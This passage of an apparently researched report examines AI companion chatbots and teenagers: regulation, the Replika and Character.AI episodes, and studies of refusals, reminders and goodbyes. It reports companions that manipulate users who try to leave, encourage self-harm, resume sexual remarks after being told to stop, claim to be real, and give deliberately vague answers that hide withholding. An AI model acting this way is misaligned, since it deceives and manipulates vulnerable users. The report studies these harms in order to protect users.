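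Other senators have proposed milder rules. A bill by Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, as partly a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

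Both parties support legislation on children's online safety, but the House and Senate disagree about what it should contain. The House passed a package of measures by a large majority on 29 June 2026, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, which cover addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

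The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions for harm to young people, how they enforce age limits, and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry itself restricts nothing, because the commission used a power to gather information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could still be very useful, because the companies have records of how teenagers' use changed after each new safety measure, and outside researchers have almost no other way to get them.

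### Rules outside the United States

Australia has gone furthest in requiring age checks for particular content. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. They require companion chatbot services to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, with age assurance where needed. In its guide to Character.AI, eSafety also warns that young people may come across unsuitable characters because any user can create characters.

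The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways that cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to show both the exploitation and the harm. Data protection law has had more effect on companion chatbots so far, since Italy used it against Replika.

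China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companions, and a person to take over the conversation when a user expressed suicidal intent. Having a person take over would go well beyond showing a helpline message and would be very expensive on a platform with millions of users.

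### Should companies bar minors, restrict content or give notices?

Common Sense Media thinks nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. In its risk assessment of Character.AI, it warns that the app could confuse teenagers about what is real and lead to attachments that interfere with learning to form human relationships. It accepts that the app may help with loneliness but considers the evidence weak. A ban on minors also removes the need to predict every way a conversation might go wrong. Character.AI acknowledged in its announcement that harm might come from the relationship itself. If it does, forbidding particular topics will not prevent it.

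This precautionary argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a ban would also harm some of the teenagers it is meant to protect. It applies equally to someone who can't stop using a companion chatbot and someone who writes pirate stories with one at weekends. Its benefit also depends on what teenagers do instead. If they sleep more or call a friend, the ban has worked, but if they lie about their age or move to an obscure app with no crisis messages, they may be worse off.

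Ambrose argues against bans more broadly, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. She agrees that recent deaths show a need for regulation, but argues that blanket bans cut children off from useful tools and that checking everyone's age forces companies to collect more personal data from both adults and children. She proposes an optional "child flag" on phones and computers. A parent would set it once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the user. She would also let parents set time limits rather than have the law set them.

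The flag would be cheaper and more private than checking identity documents, and it would probably work well for a 10-year-old with a new tablet. It looks weaker for the teenagers at most risk. A parent has to know about the problem and act, and some teenagers turn to companion chatbots because of trouble with their parents. The flag also covers only the child's own device, and Sewell tried to reach his companion on his mother's devices, which wouldn't have carried a flag.

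Content restrictions let teenagers keep using companion chatbots while blocking conversations that almost everyone agrees are harmful, such as a chatbot flirting with a 13-year-old. Legislators can prohibit that flirting without settling whether companions cause loneliness. Ambrose opposes content restrictions in general, partly because laws often define harm vaguely, but she too wants companies to deal with children's suicidal thoughts. Vagueness is the objection that worries me least, because a law can name sexual roleplay quite precisely.

 

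The safety tests showed that filters detect topics better than they detect a teenager's relationship with the chatbot, but stricter filters would interrupt more teenagers who are sad or only playing.

Notices and break reminders are the least demanding restrictions for companies and users. A company can add them in a few days without knowing anyone's age, and a teenager who has lost track of time may welcome one. But many heavy users already know that the companion isn't human and that it is late, so after a notice they still face the same hard decision about whether to stop.

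The effect of any of these approaches depends heavily on which products the law covers. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have lobbied states for rules that exempt some of their main products. Barring companion apps while exempting general-purpose assistants would leave lonely teenagers with chatbots that the law doesn't cover, though the exemption may sound sensible because most people use these assistants for homework or recipes.

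## What happened when companions were changed or withdrawn

No researcher has randomly assigned teenagers to lose access to companions, but companies have changed or withdrawn them. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment, comparing users' lives before and after an event the researchers didn't control. Three episodes come closest to showing what a restriction does. Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Researchers have studied the Replika change in some detail, but mainly in adults. The two Character.AI episodes affected teenagers directly, but hardly anyone has measured the results.

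### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexually inappropriate content from the chatbot. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere.

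Without warning, companions that had flirted with users the day before replied "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and many didn't know why it had changed or whether the change would last. Only subscribers could use erotic roleplay, but people on the free version also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), some users described their companions as "lobotomized", and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

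On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. The Italian authority had acted to protect children, but most of the people who lost the earlier version were probably adults, and most of them lived outside Italy.

### What the Reddit posts recorded

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers also searched for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone".

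| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year can't explain it. They also found none around another Replika update in June 2023, so users evidently don't react this way to every update. The removal of erotic roleplay very likely caused the rise in negative posts.

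It is much less clear how far the change harmed people's mental health. Mentions of mental health problems became five times as common, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents this as part of the first causal evidence that altering an app can harm users. But the increase is measured from only four posts. Posts per day also quadrupled, so many of the February posts may have come from people who rarely wrote in January, and upset users have more reason to write than contented ones. De Freitas and colleagues themselves say this part of their work can't establish causation.

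Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in Replika, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. The labels were therefore rough, but most of the people who were sad were sad about the companion. Posts mentioning refunds outnumbered those mentioning mental health problems five to one, so a good part of the reaction came from angry customers who had paid for a feature and lost it.

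The data end on the last day of February, more than three weeks before Luka offered the old version back, so they don't show how long the distress lasted or whether the offer ended it. The researchers didn't follow individual users or ask about sleep and friendships. People who quietly left Replika, or were relieved to be rid of it, would rarely post in its forums. The posters' ages are unknown. The users in the researchers' surveys and experiments were adults, with average ages between 31 and 52.

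### Worse than losing a car, but not as bad as losing a pet

In one of the surveys, 120 Replika users imagined that seven things no longer existed: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. They rated how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika scored 64 out of 100 for mourning, below a pet (75) and above everything else, including a favourite brand (47).

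The users also rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, and they rated losing Replika about the same as losing a favourite app or car. They apparently distinguished annoyance at losing something useful from grief, which they associated more with Replika.

These users were probably more attached than most. The researchers found them through Replika's official forums, with the help of its chief executive, and 49% regarded the companion as a partner. The users were also predicting their feelings, and people often overestimate how bad a loss will make them feel. The list included no people, so we can't tell from the scores whether losing a companion is like losing a friend. However, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, describes users who reported grief comparable to that of losing a person.

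### When a companion turns cold

To test cause and effect more directly, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine one of four situations after an update. The companion either behaved as before or turned cold, losing interest in deep conversation and rejecting attempts to spend time together. In half of the situations, the company let users go back to the earlier version. The table gives the average mourning scores out of 100.

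| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

When the companion had turned cold, the option to go back reduced mourning by about 12 points, but mourning was still far higher than when nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, being offered the option made people feel slightly worse, perhaps because they suspected the company had changed something they couldn't see.

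Even an improvement can be upsetting. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 302 users to imagine one of three scenarios. Mourning scores averaged 14 among users who imagined that their companion stayed the same, 21 among those who imagined that it had become much better at understanding language, and 40 among those who imagined that it could now talk to thousands more people at once and be in love with hundreds of them.

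These updates were imagined, and real ones could hurt more or less. Still, the results suggest that safety updates could hurt users. If Captain Mara stops joking and starts recommending counsellors, her user may feel rejected, even if the company considers the more cautious model an improvement.

### Outages and new models

Outages and model updates also disrupt these relationships, even when companies don't mean to restrict anyone. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. A third felt that a character had died when a model update changed its personality. The last two users still had the character's name, and perhaps the whole chat history, but no longer recognised the character.

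The researchers' largest example involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the standard menu. Users who were attached to GPT-4o's personality complained, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. One user in the Reddit collection compared an update to an unwanted breakup.

Some users try to protect themselves from such losses. One copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Another couldn't stand waiting for access to return and built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. But a third thought that a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. If a restriction closes one app, some teenagers will probably move to another within days, while others may not find one that replaces what they had.

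Users seem to be discussing such problems more. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, studied 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to August 2025 by people describing their own romantic relationships with AI. Over time, the posts shifted from the pleasures of the relationship towards company policies, technical faults and effects on the rest of users' lives. Companies may be interfering more than they used to, or the forums may now attract more people with complaints.

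### Character.AI's bar on under-18s

Character.AI gave teenagers about four weeks' notice before it removed their access to open-ended chat, and it reduced their daily chat time during those weeks. They had more warning than Replika's users and a chance to say goodbye, but they could not expect to get their chats back before they turned 18.

The best evidence of how teenagers feel about such limits comes from Namvarpour and colleagues. Some users in their collection wanted platforms to keep sexual material away from minors and set sensible limits for younger users, but objected to losing everything else. One pointed out that many teenagers use these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. Another had relied on an app to manage their mental health but lost access because they were a minor. Users also asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

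Age checks also drove some people away. One user stopped using a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. If the user was a minor, the check did roughly what the company wanted, but it may instead have driven away an adult who was entitled to be there.

The researchers' paraphrases are undated, so some of these complaints may be about earlier limits or other apps. Unhappy users are also more likely to post. A teenager who lost the app in November and was sleeping properly by January would have little reason to write about it. Some teenagers in the group's earlier study repeatedly deleted and reinstalled Character.AI, and they might have been glad to have the company make the decision for them.

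A year later, nobody seems to have published measurements of how the ban affected teenagers' wellbeing or sleep, or of how many moved to other apps. This is the biggest gap in the evidence about restrictions, because the ban was the largest withdrawal of companions from teenagers so far. Blake and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that young people still get into the app, but don't estimate how many.

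The available numbers are also easy to misread. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports at least 2 million children among the platform's roughly 12 million monthly users. That figure may be a version of the state attorneys general's count of 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, out of 21 million American accounts. Many of those accounts must be inactive, since there are far more American accounts than monthly users worldwide, and the count would include accounts that nobody had opened since the bar. The 2 million figure therefore may not be evidence that the bar barely worked, or that huge numbers of teenagers were still there for Stories.

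Researchers could have learned a lot by comparing users just below and just above the age limit. Someone aged 17 years and 10 months leads much the same life as someone aged 18 years and 2 months, but only the younger one lost open-ended chat. If researchers had surveyed both groups in October 2025 and again the following spring, any difference in how their sleep or loneliness changed would probably have been due to the restriction. It is too late to run that first survey, but if the governor signs New York's ban on companions for minors, researchers could make the same comparison there, starting before the ban takes effect.

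### Seven weeks without knowing

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI told its users that it had filed for bankruptcy and hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform open. It said it would close the platform if it received no suitable offer. According to KQED, its chief executive told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company and that potential investors were worried about lawsuits.

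In its notice, *An Update on Character.ai*, the company linked to support resources and reminded users that they could download their data or delete their accounts. This was sensible, and more than Replika's users got in 2023. But users waited seven weeks, until 2 December, to learn that a buyer would keep the platform running. In the meantime, they couldn't know whether to say goodbye to a character or carry on as usual.

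There seems to be no published research on how users coped with the wait or how many of them opened the support page. Teenagers who had complied with the ban had lost their open-ended chats almost a year earlier. The bankruptcy meant they might also lose what they had made since then, and it was unclear who would get their past conversations.

### Who gets the conversations?

In October, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which user data the company could sell and on what terms. A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia did the same. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

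The states had also set nine conditions for any sale of user data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) reported that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of them.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which eventually won the bidding, was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose the company's $10 million offer as the opening bid for the platform and tried to keep its backer secret.

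The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms, and complained that the bidder was anonymous. The Illinois Attorney General's Office lists their other main concerns:

- The buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked.
- The buyer could pass the data on to another company without telling users or the court.
- The company had promised users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".
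- Federal law prohibits companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

They asked the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. The judge let the bid open the auction, but only if the company named the backer. Harrison Dupré reported that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The winning offer from Smirks and Pangs was more than three times its opening bid and includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a separate licence to some of Character.AI's technology, but not to users' chats. Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner with their accounts, but Character.AI says that under-18 accounts and their data won't. The states were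 still objecting after the auction, ahead of the hearing before Judge Brendan Shannon on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding under-18 accounts answers one of the states' main objections, but it may not cover many conversations that users had as children. Someone who confided in a character at 15, in 2023, is now 18, so their account presumably counts as an adult's and will transfer with everything they wrote at 15. The court could prevent this by also excluding any chats written before the user turned 18.

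*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* also doesn't specify what will happen to records that aren't transferred in the sale. The company might delete them or have to keep some as evidence for lawsuits. A teenager who wants to keep old conversations would be wise to download them before the sale closes at the end of December.

A teenager can treasure a chat log that would put them in serious danger if a stranger read it. A teenager who wants the logs gone can delete the account, but can't easily check that every copy has disappeared. Some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection lost chats they valued, while others worried that a company had kept chats they thought they had erased.

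### Does distress show that the companion was helping?

Grief over losing a companion doesn't by itself show whether the companion did people good or they were addicted to it. Someone who breaks their only pair of glasses and someone who gives up cigarettes may both be miserable for the first week. Within a few months the former smoker usually feels better, while the person without glasses still can't see.

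Researchers could apply the same test to companions. If users recover within a few months, and then sleep better and see their friends more than they did before the loss, dependence was probably a large part of the problem. If they are still lonelier than before they started using the companion, they have probably lost something that helped. De Freitas and colleagues' Reddit data cover only 26 days after the change, so they could fit either outcome.

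A companion can also help someone and make them dependent at the same time. Suppose a teenager who used to text a cousin after bad days now talks to Captain Mara instead, and this calms them down. If the app shuts down, they lose that comfort and are out of the habit of texting the cousin. The user who could no longer manage their mental health with an app may have been in this position, or may have lost the only thing that worked, but a single post isn't enough to tell which.

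*Alignment Is Not Enough* describes research which found that Replika users got comfort from the companion when they were upset, and encouragement to explore and grow, as people also do from close human relationships. They also felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had to look after. Losing the companion would deprive them of the comfort and encouragement, but it could also relieve them of the imaginary duty, though they might feel guilty at first.

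The way a company makes a change adds to the distress. Participants in the experiment only imagined a companion turning cold, yet they mourned it, so some of the pain in February 2023 probably came from feeling rejected by a character that was still there. The Replika episode is good evidence that many users were attached and that an abrupt change hurt some of them, but it provides little evidence about whether they were better off with the companion.

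### What good notice and transition would include

According to *"Death" of a Chatbot*, no platform had deliberately designed how a companion relationship should end. The study proposes four principles for doing so, based on research into grief and motivation. Namvarpour and colleagues want users to be able to pause, reset or leave a relationship without pressure, and to take valued history with them. Nobody seems to have tested a complete plan with teenagers, but the evidence so far suggests that a company withdrawing a companion should provide at least:

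- **A date and a clear reason.** Users need a few weeks' warning, and need to know whether the change is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion.
- **Some choice about the ending.** People who ended the relationship themselves had a greater sense of closure. A company could let each user pick the day of the last conversation within the notice period, and should make sure that the character doesn't beg them to stay.
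- **Control over the records.** Users should get a readable copy of their chats and a simple way to delete the originals, with confirmation that the company has done so.
- **Support from people.** The company should show crisis contacts inside the app, before access ends and again in the first days afterwards. Teenagers who used a companion to cope also need somewhere else to go, such as a staffed text line or a peer group.

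De Freitas and colleagues found that an option to go back reduces mourning. This is probably compatible with the advice to be clear about permanence, because their participants had a definite offer, while many Replika users had only rumours and a filter that seemed to change from week to week. A company should either offer a real way back or make it plain that there isn't one. It could tell a teenager under an age bar that the account will reopen at 18, if it can guarantee that.

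If a companion encourages self-harm, giving users four weeks' notice before withdrawing it exposes them to that encouragement for four more weeks. The company could instead block the dangerous content on the first day and end the rest of the relationship gradually. Luka could similarly have tightened its age checks immediately in 2023 and warned adults before their companions changed, at least outside Italy, where the order didn't apply.

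Companies should also ask a sample of users about their mood, sleep and friendships before the change and again three months later. A short questionnaire would cost very little compared with building an age check, and it would have provided most of the missing evidence about the effects of Character.AI's bar. An independent team should run it, because a company facing lawsuits has an obvious interest in the results.

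## How refusals, reminders and goodbyes are received

Refusals, reminders and time limits interrupt a teenager's relationship with a chatbot without ending it. Companies choose the wording and timing of these interruptions, and a poor choice could upset the teenager they want to protect. Researchers have tested refusals and goodbyes in experiments, but only with adults. The evidence on reminders and time limits is mostly indirect.

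### Flat, explained and partial refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that adults dislike a flat refusal more than other kinds of reply. In the study, 480 Americans saw requests to a chatbot, each with a user motive to imagine and a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. In one example, the imagined user asked for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to use against particular groups of people. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings.

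| Reply | What the chatbot does | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Declines without a reason | Worst, especially for helpfulness and satisfaction |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | In between, and better than redirection for openness |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | In between |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without openly refusing | Less than half the drop caused by a flat refusal |
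| Full compliance | Answers completely | Best |

The user's motive made almost no difference to how people rated replies. People liked full compliance best even when imagining a malicious user, so a company can't find the safest reply by asking users what they prefer. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the reply matched people's expectations. That could make refusals harder to accept from a companion than from an assistant, because a user whose companion has gone along with their requests for months will expect it to continue.

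Partial compliance deserves more caution than its ratings alone would justify. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and the chatbot never discloses that it is withholding anything. This matters little to someone who wants jokes, but a teenager who asks how to cope with panic might conclude from a vague answer that there is no better advice. After an open refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

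The experiment also differed from companion chatbot use because participants played a role, saw one reply to each request, and had no history with the chatbot. Their ratings are probably a better measure of irritation with an assistant than of the hurt people feel when the reply comes from a character they confide in.

### When the chatbot repeats itself

A second or third refusal in the same words may be worse than the first. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "refusal looping" and argues that it leads users either to escalate or to stop interacting. In one of the paper's examples, a user argues that shoplifting hurts nobody because the shop has insurance. The chatbot replies that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour, and when the user argues further, it repeats the sentence exactly.

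The study can't show that real people react this way, because a language model played the users. The researchers instructed it to become more hostile over six messages and to finish tired and disengaged. When they ran the same conversations without those instructions, the simulated users' anger hardly changed from start to finish. The instructions evidently caused the escalation, regardless of what the chatbots replied.

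The failure rates are also hard to interpret. A second language model found at least one breakdown in 64% of GPT-4o's unscripted conversations and 77% of its scripted ones. But across the five chatbots in the study, it found breakdowns in more than 80% of conversations on harmless subjects, so many of the breakdowns must have been mild.

Still, Deng and colleagues suggest a remedy that would cost companies little. After refusing, the chatbot should acknowledge what the user said and offer some way to continue. If the user objects, the next reply should contain something new.

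### Can a refusal do harm?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose that a sudden refusal can harm someone who is already distressed. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning harm caused by the safety measure itself. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it seems attentive may feel rejected or ashamed if a scripted message cuts them off, and may become less willing to ask anyone for help.

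Their main illustration is a post on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automatic safety warning interrupted. Other users they quote found refusals "limiting" or "arbitrary". Research on other technology offers some indirect support. According to the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, even a password error may make people feel rejected when a product seems human.

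Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis, and it remains one. They reason partly from psychotherapy, where a therapist who suddenly ends treatment may harm the patient. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot user can usually send another message a minute later, whereas the patient has lost the therapist. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to compare people who received an abrupt refusal with similar people who received a gentler one.

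Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that would be about a million people a week. Even if refusals rarely caused a bad reaction, many of these people would be affected. Many would also be affected if the chatbot carried on when it should have stopped.

Ni and Yang also propose a gentler procedure, the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot explains its limits early, responds to the user's feelings before mentioning any rule, offers a few safe choices, and helps the user plan a next step. One sample line is kind, honest, and ready for companies to use: "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."

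Other parts of the procedure look less safe. It has about ten steps, which is a lot for someone in danger who needs a crisis contact immediately. Some sample lines mention keeping "us" safe, as if the chatbot were also at risk. In the last step, the chatbot invites the user to come back and continue, which might suit a therapy programme but could deepen emotional dependence on a companion.

### Filters that interrupt and characters that won't stop

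Users of companion chatbots complain about too much control and about too little, as the teenagers' Reddit posts showed.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to sort 22,374 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum, by users of unknown age. About 10.5% of the posts dealt with boundaries in a conversation, including concerns about both unwanted and blocked content. One user wanted to write a story suitable for children and asked how to keep the character from going "off the rails". Another tried to write a violent scene and got no reply. A third found that telling a character to stop now worked, and that deleting the instruction afterwards kept the story tidy.

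Telling a companion to stop making sexual remarks didn't always work. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions at ages 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. One woman was writing an ordinary dinner scene on Character.AI when the character began making sexual remarks. She told it to stop, and it apologised but soon started again. Another participant argued with her companion about the same problem, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature.

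When a character continues a romance after the user asks it to stop, a likely reason is that the request becomes one line in a long conversation history. If the character's description and the previous fifty messages all point towards romance, the model will tend to continue it. A company could add a stop button outside the story that puts an instruction into every later prompt, so the user wouldn't have to argue with the character or disrupt the scene.

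Users complain when a filter stops a story they want to continue, and when a character keeps going after they say "stop." Both complaints are about who controls the story. Giving users more control would help adults with both problems, but it isn't enough for teenagers, because a 14-year-old shouldn't be in a sexual scene even if they never object to it.

In the forum, 23% of posts were about characters that forgot the plot, contradicted themselves or failed to follow the conversation, more than twice as many as were about boundaries. Users may therefore mistake a safety measure for one of these failures.

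### How often chatbots set boundaries

Chatbots often encourage attachment even when nobody has asked them to act as companions. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test of this from 53 Reddit posts in which ChatGPT users described close relationships with AI. They identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it and preferring it to people, then used language models to write 368 messages showing these behaviours. Four models from 2025 each answered every message once, and a fifth, Qwen-3, judged the answers.

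Qwen-3 checked replies for encouragement of companionship, such as claiming feelings, flattering the user, or asking questions to keep them talking. It also checked for boundaries, such as pointing out that the chatbot is software or suggesting that the user talk to another person. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. The gap was largest for Google's Gemma-3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4. When one message thanked the chatbot for being the only one who understood, Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day". Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed pleasure, but urged the user to look after their human relationships.

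When Kaffee and colleagues tested responses to messages about loneliness, grief or mental health, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 set about equally few boundaries, while Phi-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini set more. On messages about love and friendship, Claude was the most likely of the four to resist being treated as a person. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that boundaries weaken just when users become more vulnerable.

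Setting a boundary isn't always the better reply. When a user wrote about anxiety and depression, Phi-4 suggested a mental health professional, and Claude reassured the user that their feelings were valid. A good friend would probably do both. The test counts each kind of reply but doesn't measure how anyone felt afterwards. Newer models may also behave differently.

### One request, three replies

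Suppose the user who failed an exam writes to Captain Mara again. They say that nobody at home will understand and that they are never going back. They tell Mara to stay in character tonight because they don't want to hear that she's a chatbot.

The app could refuse flatly by replying, "I can't continue this conversation." This avoids encouraging the user to withdraw from their family, but adults in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated this kind of reply worst, and Ni and Yang expect it to do harm. The app would also fail to ask the most important question, which is what the user means by "never going back." It could mean a sulk, a plan to run away, or something worse.

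A warm refusal would pause the story and suggest a next step. The app might write: "I'm pausing the story because this sounds real. Are you safe tonight? Who could you message about the exam?" It would show a crisis contact if the user seemed in danger. Adults preferred refusals that gave a reason or an alternative over flat refusals, which modestly supports this approach. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 11- to 15-year-olds found an openly artificial chatbot fairly helpful, though they felt less close to it. The most important outcome is whether a distressed teenager goes on to message someone, and neither study shows that this would happen.

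If Mara complies fully, she clears a bunk and promises the user can stay aboard forever. The user would probably like this reply best and might well feel less lonely for an hour, as adults did after talking to a caring companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. But her promise would repeat the mistake Replika often made in Juneja and Lomidze's tests, when it agreed with users who were withdrawing from other people.

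In a reply between the last two, Mara could keep her gruff voice, offer the bunk for the evening, and ask who on shore should hear about the exam first, declining only the part about never going home. This seems the best choice for ordinary exam misery because it keeps the comfort and still encourages the teenager to turn to other people. If there is any sign of suicidal thoughts, the app should drop the role immediately, because role-play can make it unclear what either side means. The talk of coming home in Sewell Setzer's last exchange was ambiguous in this way.

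### Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human

New York and California now require companion chatbots to regularly remind some users that they aren't talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, warned in a February 2026 opinion paper that these reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

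The laws are based on the idea that people will become less dependent on a companion if they remember that it has no feelings. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that there was no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. Several studies, including one by Namvarpour and colleagues, have found that people who know that chatbots are machines still become attached to them.

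Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also see two ways reminders could backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder might encourage the attachment that lawmakers want to prevent. It might also sadden an isolated person by pointing out that their one source of support isn't human. They fear that, in the most extreme cases, a user might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, and they mention one young person's final message expressing such a wish. That single message is a reason to word reminders carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder would have made things worse.

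The first of these dangers is less convincing. If users already know that the chatbot is artificial, they learn nothing new from a notice, and it isn't obvious why it would make them confide more. The second is easier to believe, because a known fact can still hurt when someone brings it up at a bad time, as when a guest at a party mentions a parent's illness.

Some users also seem less certain that their companion is virtual than this argument assumes. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, one companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth". Another promised a participant that he would find her if he came into the real world, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me". Another participant knew that his companion was virtual but was still deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. Reminders might help the woman but only upset the man.

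A rule that characters must not claim to be real would probably do more good than a notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't a person, because a character could keep repeating the claim between notices. The rule would need an exception for fiction. A character such as Captain Mara could talk about her ship as part of a story, but give a straight answer when the user sincerely asks whether she exists.

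The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing reminders with young people, but it compared whole styles of conversation. To test reminders, researchers would have to randomly vary them and their timing, then track users' loneliness and attachment for some weeks. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. Until such research is done, a company could reasonably show the reminder at the start of a session and avoid interrupting someone who has just described feeling alone.

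### What happens when a user says goodbye

Many companion apps make it harder to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of the most downloaded. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was manipulative.

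The shares were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app built to support wellbeing, had none. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the figure "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

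Users get these manipulative replies only after saying goodbye, and people often just close the app. Users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations on Flourish and in an earlier trial, and in 23% on an older chatbot, Cleverbot. In very long conversations, the share was more than half. If Character.AI users said goodbye in 12% of conversations, they would get a manipulative reply in about 3% of all conversations. For a heavy user who said goodbye half the time, the figure would be about 13%.

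The audit can't show whether companies planned these replies. A language model trained on romantic fiction may produce pleas to stay without being instructed to, and on Character.AI other users write the characters. Whatever the cause, Flourish shows that an app can avoid such replies.

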